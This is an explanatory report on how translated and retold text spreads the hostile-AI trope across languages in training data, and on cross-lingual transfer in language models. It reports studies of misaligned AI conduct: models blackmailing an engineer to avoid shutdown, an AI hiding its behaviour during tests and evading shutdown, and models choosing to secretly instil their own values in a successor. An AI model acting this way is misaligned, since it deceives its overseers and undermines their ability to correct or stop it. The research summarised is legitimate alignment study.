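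For *HPLT 3.0*, native or fluent speakers read samples in 23 languages and marked any text that seemed unnatural. They marked an estimated 24–30% of documents in Czech, 10–21% in French and 2–8% in Chinese. The category included keyword lists and boilerplate as well as obvious machine translation, and readers applied it very differently. One reader of Czech marked 34% of documents and another marked 1%. Neither would have noticed a good machine translation, and *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) warns that web collections contain machine translations that look just like human ones.

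According to OBDILCI, about 15% of websites are multilingual, averaging five languages each. At that rate, 100 sites have 160 language versions between them. Sixty of these, or 38%, are additional versions of a site that already exists in another language, and most are probably translations. This rough estimate can't give the translated share of training text, because it counts every version equally, however much text it contains. The originals also may not be in English.

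Developers also produce translations themselves. For *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) machine-translated 155 million English web documents into 36 languages, producing about 4.8 trillion tokens. In 19 of the 24 languages they compared, the translated text is larger than the HPLT 3.0 collection of ordinary web text. In Maltese it is 182 times as large, so a developer who combined the two would have Maltese text that was more than 99% translated. The translations in all 36 languages come from the same English documents, so if a tenth of those about AI mention the Terminator, about a tenth of the Finnish, Irish and Maltese versions will too.

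A model may be trained on only part of an available collection. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes 2.83 trillion tokens in 22 Indian languages, which the company made by translating English documents. The larger model's extra training in Indian languages used only about 10 billion tokens, including some original text. NVIDIA is releasing the rest, so other developers can use it.

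Translation into English makes the language shares misleading in the other direction. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) describes FineTranslations, a collection of web pages machine-translated into English from hundreds of languages. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA translated pages from nine languages, including Chinese, Polish and Japanese, into English. A Polish robot story in such a collection would count as English text, even though its plot came from elsewhere.

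### A retold test of four chatbots

Retelling is harder to detect than translation. In September 2026 the Chinese site Ifeng published Yu Lei's *AI回答如何毁灭人类，杀手机器人被排在最后* ("AI answers how to destroy humanity, and killer robots come last"). It summarises a test by the American outlet Business Insider, whose reporters asked four American chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok) to describe how AI might lead to human extinction and to rank the scenarios by likelihood. The chatbots gave broadly similar answers, rating robots like those in *The Terminator* as the least likely danger and people who use AI to make biological weapons or attack computer networks as a more urgent one.

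Yu wrote the summary in Chinese and named the source, so it isn't a translation in the usual sense, and software that looks for awkward machine translation would probably not flag it. But the test, chatbots, film and conclusions all come from the American article, and the summary includes no Chinese chatbot, expert or story. A model that read both versions would mostly read the same content twice.

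The summary is also hard to classify by trope. A count based on a search for the film's Chinese title would include it as an example of Hollywood's influence, although the chatbots dismissed the film's scenario. Yet according to Yu, Gemini described the most likely catastrophe as an advanced AI that hides its real behaviour during tests and eventually evades human attempts to shut it down. This is close to Skynet's story without the skeletal robots, so a reader counting uprisings would have to decide whether to include the summary.

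Some retellings are less faithful. *Global Times* turned the Hugging Face break-in into a story about a Chinese rescue, adding a moral that the American reports lacked. Retold news therefore has to count as partly imported and partly original.

### A worked example

In this invented example, 30% of English documents about AI contain the trope of a machine that turns on its makers. Of the non-English documents about AI, 40% are translations or close retellings of English ones, and 30% of these also contain the trope. The other 60% are original, and only 10% of them contain it.

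The share for all non-English text is then 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18%. If the collection is 80% English, the overall share is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 18% = 27.6%. This is only 2.4 percentage points below the share for English text, even though the trope is only a third as common in text originally written in other languages.

With these trope rates, the trope's overall share is 30 − 20 × (1 − *e*) × (1 − *t*) per cent, where *e* is the English share of the collection and *t* is the translated share of the rest. The product of the two bracketed terms is the share of the collection that is original non-English text, the only part that lowers the trope's overall share. In the example, this product is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%.

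| English share of the collection | 10% of the rest translated | 40% translated | 80% translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (like Llama 2) | 28.2% | 28.8% | 29.6% |
| 80% | 26.4% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| 60% (like Apertus) | 22.8% | 25.2% | 28.4% |
| 43% (like Common Crawl) | 19.7% | 23.2% | 27.7% |

If a developer cut the English share from 80% to 43%, but 80% of the non-English text consisted of translations, the trope's share would be 27.7%, about the same as in the original example. At 90% English, the translated share hardly matters because there is so little non-English text.

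The overall share also depends on which other languages are in the mix. If all the foreign text in the first example were in a language whose original documents contain the trope 5% of the time, the overall share would be 27.0%. If that rate were 25%, the overall share would be 29.4%. At 40%, adding the foreign text would raise the overall share to 31.2%. Tezuka's warring computers and Dneprov's metal crabs suggest that foreign text does not necessarily portray AI more gently than English text does.

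These calculations don't measure how many new stories non-English text adds. If one in every hundred of the original foreign documents told a story that English lacks, such stories would make up 0.12% of the collection, or 1,200 documents in a million. The trope's share could be 27.6% with or without them. The calculations also don't show whether a model makes any use of so few documents.

### Filters and duplicates

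Before training a model, developers remove duplicate web pages and pages they judge to be poor quality, and both steps can change how common a trope is in the training data.

Software for finding near-duplicates usually breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words or characters and looks for documents that share many of them. An English article and its Thai translation share almost none, apart from a few names and numbers, so the software keeps both. The Singaporean and Malaysian reprints of the Associated Press story about "Skynet Day" were in English and nearly identical to the original, so the software would probably keep only one copy. If a Malaysian paper had translated the story into Malay, the software would have kept that version too.

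The effect can be large for a widely reprinted article. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 English sites carry an American agency story and that one site in each of 20 other languages carries a translation. Before duplicates are removed, 9% of the copies are non-English. After the software reduces each language to a single copy, 21 copies remain, all telling the same story, and 20 of them (95%) are non-English. Removing duplicates therefore makes the English text more varied but leaves the repetition across languages.

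Developers may also treat languages differently. Oepen and colleagues removed near-duplicates across the whole collection for most languages, but only within each crawl of the web for English, Russian and Chinese, because comparing pages across crawls in those languages would have taken too much computing. An English page that appeared in ten crawls could therefore remain in the collection ten times. The previous version's developers treated all languages alike, and English made up 35% of its tokens. In the new version, English made up 55%. The uneven treatment may explain part of the increase, though the new version also draws on much more raw text.

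Quality filters could either reduce or increase the share of translated English content in non-English training text. A strict filter would remove the clumsy translations that Thompson and colleagues found, and with them some English content. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a method that adapts its filters to each of more than 1,000 languages, which should reduce the risk of discarding good text merely because it doesn't look like English. But modern translations of carefully chosen English pages may pass more easily than original forum posts or fiction. NVIDIA's quality filter for *Nemotron 3 Nano* was not very dependable with foreign material, and gave high scores to some everyday conversations and advertisements after they were translated into English.

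The tests developers use to choose text probably favour English content more strongly. In *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), NVIDIA compared several kinds of multilingual text by training models on each and testing them in eight languages. Questions and answers translated from English web text led to the best average score, ahead of original web pages, so NVIDIA gave the translated questions and answers much more weight. But the test, Global-MMLU, is itself largely a translation of an English one.

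Idahl and colleagues similarly found that, on a broad set of tests in five languages, models trained on translated English scored about 15% higher than models trained on the same amount of original web text. The translated documents also tended to resemble the test questions more. In Norwegian, however, the models trained on original text did better on idioms and local knowledge. Local stories about machines are presumably closer to that kind of knowledge than to exam questions, so a developer who looked only at the overall score would discard some of the text most likely to contain those stories.

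Some of those stories aren't on the web. About 12,300 scanned books supplied 723 million of the 915 million words in the Yiddish collection that Katz and colleagues built. Works like H. Leivick's verse play *The Golem* (1921) are more likely to be in such a collection than in a web crawl. For a language with a rich literature and few websites, scanning books could add more new stories about artificial beings than further crawling would.

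### Counting the trope

No published study appears to have counted AI tropes by language in training text. The closest figures come from an experiment in English. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) wrote a list of nearly 700 terms to remove discussion of AI from a large collection of web text. Names such as "Skynet" and "HAL 9000", technical terms, and the names of AI companies were each enough to flag a document, as was a word like "robot" in the same document as one like "kills" or "dangerous". The list flagged 9.30% of the main training text and 7.88% of the smaller, higher-quality set used after it.

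These figures can't replace the 30% in the worked example. They are shares of all documents rather than of documents about AI, and they cover neutral discussion of AI as well as hostile machines. Tice and colleagues preferred flagging too much to missing anything. One flagged document reports on a public discussion at a university about the ethics of military AI. The list included "transformer", so it could also have caught articles about the electricity grid. The researchers also aimed to catch all 230 sample documents about hostile machines while flagging less than 10% of the collection, so the total was bound to be below 10%.

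To work in other languages, the list would need local names and readers to check the matches, as the Chinese word for Skynet shows. HPLT 3.0 has the text for a proper count. Anyone can download it, and it labels types of writing, such as news reports, in 104 languages. Readers could take random documents about AI in each language and record whether a machine turns on its makers and whether the content came from English.

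Measuring dilution would require reading relatively few documents. If the true rates were 30% in English and 10% in original Turkish text, about 62 documents from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Finding new stories would require far more reading. For a 95% chance of finding even one example of a story that occurs in one document in a thousand, readers would need about 3,000 documents in that language, and they would have to know English fiction well enough to recognise that the story was new.

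## Whether language models keep the stories of different languages apart

How often a trope appears in training text matters only if it affects what a model later writes or does. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in a 2025 essay that it might, and called the danger self-fulfilling misalignment. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend. Developers tell a language model that it is an AI, so it may behave as the AIs in its training text usually do. If those AIs mostly deceive people and resist being switched off, the model may do the same. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Turner as saying the idea is still "pretty hypothetical".

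### The main experiment

Tice and colleagues tested the hypothesis by training models from scratch that differed only in their training text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens that included higher-quality text. One model was trained on the unaltered text. For another, the researchers removed every document flagged by their list of AI terms. For the rest, they added documents generated by other language models about AIs in high-stakes situations, ranging from research papers and news articles to science fiction and film plot summaries. In one set of these documents, the AIs took the harmful action, and in the other they took the safe one. When added throughout training, the documents made up about 1% of the text.

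The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and had it choose between two actions in 4,174 situations. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either follow the developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own values. Of these situations, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the added documents covered them too. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and the added documents did not cover them, so they test whether an effect spreads beyond situations the model has read about.

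| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions | Article questions after tuning as an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 41% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Misaligned AIs added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 48% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 12% |
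| Well-behaved AIs added only at the end | 1% | 1% | 14% |

Training on text about AI clearly changed the models' choices, and adding good examples had a larger effect than removing bad ones. A model that guessed at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the 45% for ordinary web text is not evidence that the model favours misaligned actions. Some of that 45% may be confusion, because the order of the two options influenced this model more than any of the others. The 74% is well above chance and much harder to attribute to guessing or confusion.

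The timing of the added documents mattered more than their quantity. Some models were trained on them only at the end, and others throughout. The first group received about a tenth as many documents, yet its choices changed more before tuning. Surprisingly, after tuning, the model trained throughout on documents about misaligned AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that having many examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. If so, a developer can't predict how a finished model will behave just from the number of hostile machines in its training text.

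The experiment doesn't show that films caused any of this. The filter removed neutral discussion of AI as well as mentions of Skynet, and the added documents mixed fiction with supposed research and news. Tice and colleagues tested friendly fiction separately by rewriting public-domain stories to include a kindly AI. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a steadfast AI companion. These stories worked much less well than documents about the test situations, perhaps because most of their text was plot and scenery. The researchers did not test hostile fiction on its own.

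They also trained the models on English. About 100,000 of the 2.15 million conversations used for tuning came from a multilingual collection, but they did not compare languages. No one seems to have repeated the experiment with training text in several languages.

### What AI companies have said

In tests published in 2025, Anthropic's Claude models and those of other companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Anthropic later attributed this behavior to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Euronews, 2026).

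Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. The researchers think that in an unfamiliar situation the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs before that training. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers then trained models on invented stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

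This is good evidence that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence about what caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. Kutasov and colleagues write only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, and they don't trace the behaviour to particular documents. Their success with fiction seems to conflict with Tice's weak result. The results may differ because Anthropic's stories narrated the AI's reasons for acting well, while Tice's were mostly about other things. Anthropic also used far more capable models.

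In a different failure, a model trained on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, found patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona" that controlled the failure most strongly. According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), this pattern responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in the training text. These fictional characters could be humans, such as gangsters, as well as computers.

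In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web pages for the documents behind such patterns and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful power. Further training on those pages did not reliably make models malicious, but training on questions and answers that software had generated from the same content did. Stories about villains may therefore give a model a character it can play without causing it to play that character.

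### How a model carries a story between languages

Whether a model brings up Skynet with a user writing in Japanese also depends on cross-lingual transfer, in which a model working in one language uses what it learned from text in another.

A model converts each piece of a word into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers that each alter it. The early layers deal mostly with the particular language, for example by reassembling Arabic words from fragments. In the middle layers, the lists for words with the same meaning become similar, whatever their language. The late layers turn the result into words in the language the model is writing.

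Suppose a model has read many English stories in which a ship's computer disobeys its crew. Training links the model's middle-layer representation of a ship's computer with disobedience. If a user later asks in Japanese for a story about a ship's computer, the early layers produce a similar representation, which activates the same link, and the late layers express the disobedience in Japanese. The model can do this without having read a Japanese story with that plot.

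The best-known early evidence came from Wendler and colleagues in 2024. They converted the contents of each layer of Llama 2 into words while the model translated between languages. When it translated the French *fleur* into Chinese, for example, the English "flower" became the most likely word partway through the layers, before the Chinese word did. According to *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), they concluded that English served as an internal pivot even when neither language in the task was English.

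Llama 2's training text was mostly English, so the pivot might simply have been the model's main language. To find out, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on five languages with the English share varying from 90% to 20%. They also trained one on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese and no English at all. For each feature, meaning a pattern of activity inside the model, they measured the share *p* of its activity that occurred in each language and calculated

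*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature active only in German scores 0, and one equally active in all five languages scores 1. A feature split evenly between two of the five scores 0.43. In every twelve-layer model, the average score rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the end. The model without English showed the same pattern, so a model can share meanings between languages without using English as the go-between. English may still have more influence on those meanings when it makes up most of the text.

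These scores show that the features are shared but not that the model uses them. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) tests this by changing a model's internal representations. In one example, while the model EuroLLM translates the Estonian word for "skirt" into French, the researchers replace its representation of the word with one for "mill", averaged from translations between Spanish and English and between Polish and Russian. If the model then writes *moulin*, the French for "mill", the representation must carry a meaning that the model can express in French even though it came from other languages. Across 256 pairs of nouns, this worked about as well as ordinary translation, or better, for most combinations of languages. The shared meanings appeared early in training, but how well a language connected to them depended on how much text in that language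 the model had been trained on.

Some doubts remain about how to interpret such work. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) examines whether different methods for detecting a model's internal language agree when applied to the same internal states. The finding that models share meanings across languages has wider support than the finding that their internal language is English. Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, describes Anthropic's report that Claude 3.5 Haiku used similar internal circuits for the same prompt in three languages. In MIT's *Like human brains, large language models reason about diverse data*, the researcher Wu says training might favour this arrangement because languages have a lot of knowledge in common, and a model need not store a separate copy for each.

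### Limits on transfer

Plots and tendencies to misbehave are more complicated than nouns. *PRISM* (2026) provides the closest evidence on behaviour, from experiments on models that use software tools. Working from one language at a time, the researchers estimated an internal pattern that makes violations more or less frequent, then added it while the model worked in another language. In a Qwen model, the pattern raised the rate of violations by 64 percentage points in other languages, compared with 59 in the language it came from. In a Llama model, it raised the rate by 14 points in other languages, compared with 24 in the original language. A behavioural tendency can therefore carry over fully to other languages in one model and lose almost half its strength in another.

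The English pattern did not transfer best, though the idea of an English pivot might suggest that it would. In Qwen it transferred worst, raising violations in Spanish by only 20 points.

Facts also often fail to transfer between languages. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues describe models that correctly answer a multi-step question in English but fail on the same question in another language. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that one model's internal representations were closer to the English ones for large languages than for small ones, so large languages probably share more with English. Transfer into English can fail too. *Same Lesson, Different Story* (2026) cites a test of cultural knowledge on which the best models did worse after researchers translated the questions into English.

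Most models therefore probably lie somewhere between full sharing and full separation. A simple formula shows what difference this makes. Let *s* be the degree of separation, from 0 to 1. If a model's stories reflected the text it had read, the share of its AI stories in a given language that contained an uprising would be

*s* × (the trope's share in that language's text) + (1 − *s*) × (its share in all the text).

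In the invented example, where 80% of the collection is in English, the trope appears in 30% of English documents about AI, 18% of those in other languages, and 27.6% overall.

| Degree of separation | Stories in English | Stories in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully separate) | 30.0% | 18.0% |
| 0.5 | 28.8% | 22.8% |
| 0 (fully shared) | 27.6% | 27.6% |

Full sharing raises the rate in other languages by 9.6 points but lowers the English rate by only 2.4. The effect of English on the other languages is four times as large as their effect on English because the collection contains four times as much English text.

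Transfer between languages could still help a rare story spread. An English-speaking user who asked for a tale about a military computer might get something like Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, whose machine considers war too trivial for its attention, even if the book appeared in the training data only in Polish. But the formula assumes that models reproduce tropes at the rates found in their training data, and there is good reason to think that they exaggerate the common ones.

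### Stories that models write for different countries

For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to generate 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. The prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", with the nationality changed for each country. The most frequent word was "heart", and the plot was the same for nearly every country. Someone lives in or returns to a small town, finds that the community is losing touch with its traditions, and fixes this by organising an event. Norwegian heroines met forest spirits, and in one Ghanaian story the young had forgotten the old dances because they were absorbed in their smartphones.

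If the model treated AI stories the same way, a Brazilian and a Korean might get the same story about a rebellious computer, with different street names. But Rettberg and Wigers varied the country rather than the language. They wanted stories in English, and they included the word "potential" in the prompt partly because the model usually switched to the local language without it. They closely read stories from only four countries and sampled others, so their description of the plot relies partly on word counts. GPT-4o-mini was also a small model, and newer models may write more varied stories.

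In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026), Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues measured sameness more systematically. They had five models write children's stories in English for 193 nationalities on 125 topics, such as honesty and corruption, producing 120,625 stories per model. They then deleted the words most closely associated with each nationality until a program could no longer identify which country a story was for, which required removing only 9–17% of the vocabulary. After the deletions, stories for different countries shared more long runs of words than the originals had, which suggests that the models had been filling in a template. In their illustration, an American boy and an Indian boy both return extra change to a shop, one after baseball and a sandwich and the other after cricket and a samosa.

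Results are less uniform in studies that vary the language. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) describes about 350,000 generated children's stories in eight languages. Character roles, settings and themes varied considerably between languages, and patterns found in English did not always hold in the others. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 stories per model in English and German with human fiction. The models' settings differed from those of human writers in ways that depended on both the model and the language. Models evidently don't write one English story and translate it. But the differences may not come from local storytelling, because a model that writes a language badly will also produce different stories in it.

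*Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) addresses that question more directly by comparing generated stories with authentic ones from three Indian regional traditions. Stories from two models resembled the intended tradition more than the other two traditions, but stories generated for different traditions were also more alike than the authentic ones would predict. Prompts in the regional language made the stories less faithful to the tradition. The models had apparently learned something about these traditions but used it better when prompted in English. If that also holds for stories about AI, a Tamil speaker might get a robot story closer to Tamil tradition by asking for it in English.

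Language models can give stories in different languages similar morals as well as similar plots. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, collected the morals that people drew from stories in 14 combinations of language and culture, then had models do the same. People liked the models' morals, but these varied much less between languages than the human ones and relied on a narrower set of values. A model could therefore learn about the robot in *Enthiran* and still draw the usual lesson from it.

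None of these studies was designed to collect stories about AI. The closest is a study by Nina Beguš of the University of California, Berkeley, who compared human and ChatGPT stories about people and their artificial creations. According to Pohl, writing for the university, the people's stories were richer and more varied, while the AI systems produced slight variations on one story. The newer models were more inclusive in some ways, and a quarter of their stories had same-sex love interests. Beguš did not compare languages, and there seems to be no published study of how often AI uprisings appear in models' stories about AI in different languages.

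### An experiment to settle the question

Such a count would be easy to make but hard to interpret. If a commercial model wrote about Skynet-like computers in Turkish, researchers could not tell whether it had learned this image from English text or from Turkish retellings. To separate these causes, they would have to control the model's training data, as Tice and colleagues did.

Researchers could train four models on the same mixture of English, Japanese, Polish and Turkish text, changing only the documents about AI. Readers would first separate the originals among those documents from the translations and retellings.

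| Model | AI documents in English | AI documents in Japanese and Polish | AI documents in Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| With originals | Kept | Original works and articles | Removed |
| With translations | Kept | Translations from English | Removed |
| Originals only | Removed | Original works and articles | Removed |

The researchers would replace the removed documents with documents on other subjects in the same language, so that every model was trained on equal amounts of each language. They would also match the quantity of originals and translations. All the models would be trained on Turkish text, but none of it would be about AI, so any AI stories they generated in Turkish would have to draw on other languages.

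Each model would then write stories about intelligent machines in all four languages. Readers who didn't know which model had written a story would record its plot and moral. The models would also answer human translations of Tice's questions.

If the originals changed the model's stories in Japanese and Polish but not in English and Turkish, the model would be keeping the languages separate, whereas a change in all four would mean it was pooling them. Comparing the effects of the originals and the translations would show whether the originals mattered because of their content or only because they added more text about AI. The model trained only on originals would test transfer into English most directly, because its English stories about AI could not come from English discussion of AI.

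The researchers would need about 293 stories per model in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in the share of stories with uprisings, at the usual 5% significance level. Training would cost much more than generating the stories. Tice and colleagues estimated that each of their models cost about $35,000, and they could afford only one run of each. Two runs on identical text can differ by chance, so a careful team would train each model at least three times. At that price, twelve runs would cost about $420,000, and the models might need to be larger to learn four languages well.

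A cheaper version would start from an existing open multilingual model and add new text only at the end of training, the stage at which Tice's additions had large effects. The researchers could invent a plot, such as a lighthouse computer that pretends to be broken so that the keeper won't lose his job, and write several thousand versions of it in Korean. They would ask the model for Korean, English and Turkish stories about lighthouse computers before and after the extra training. If the plot became much more common in English and Turkish, the increase could only have come from the Korean text. This would show whether a model can carry a new story from one language to another, but not how much of its existing picture of AI had spread that way. The researchers should also repeat the test after tuning the model to act as an assistant, since tuning reversed one of Tice's main results.
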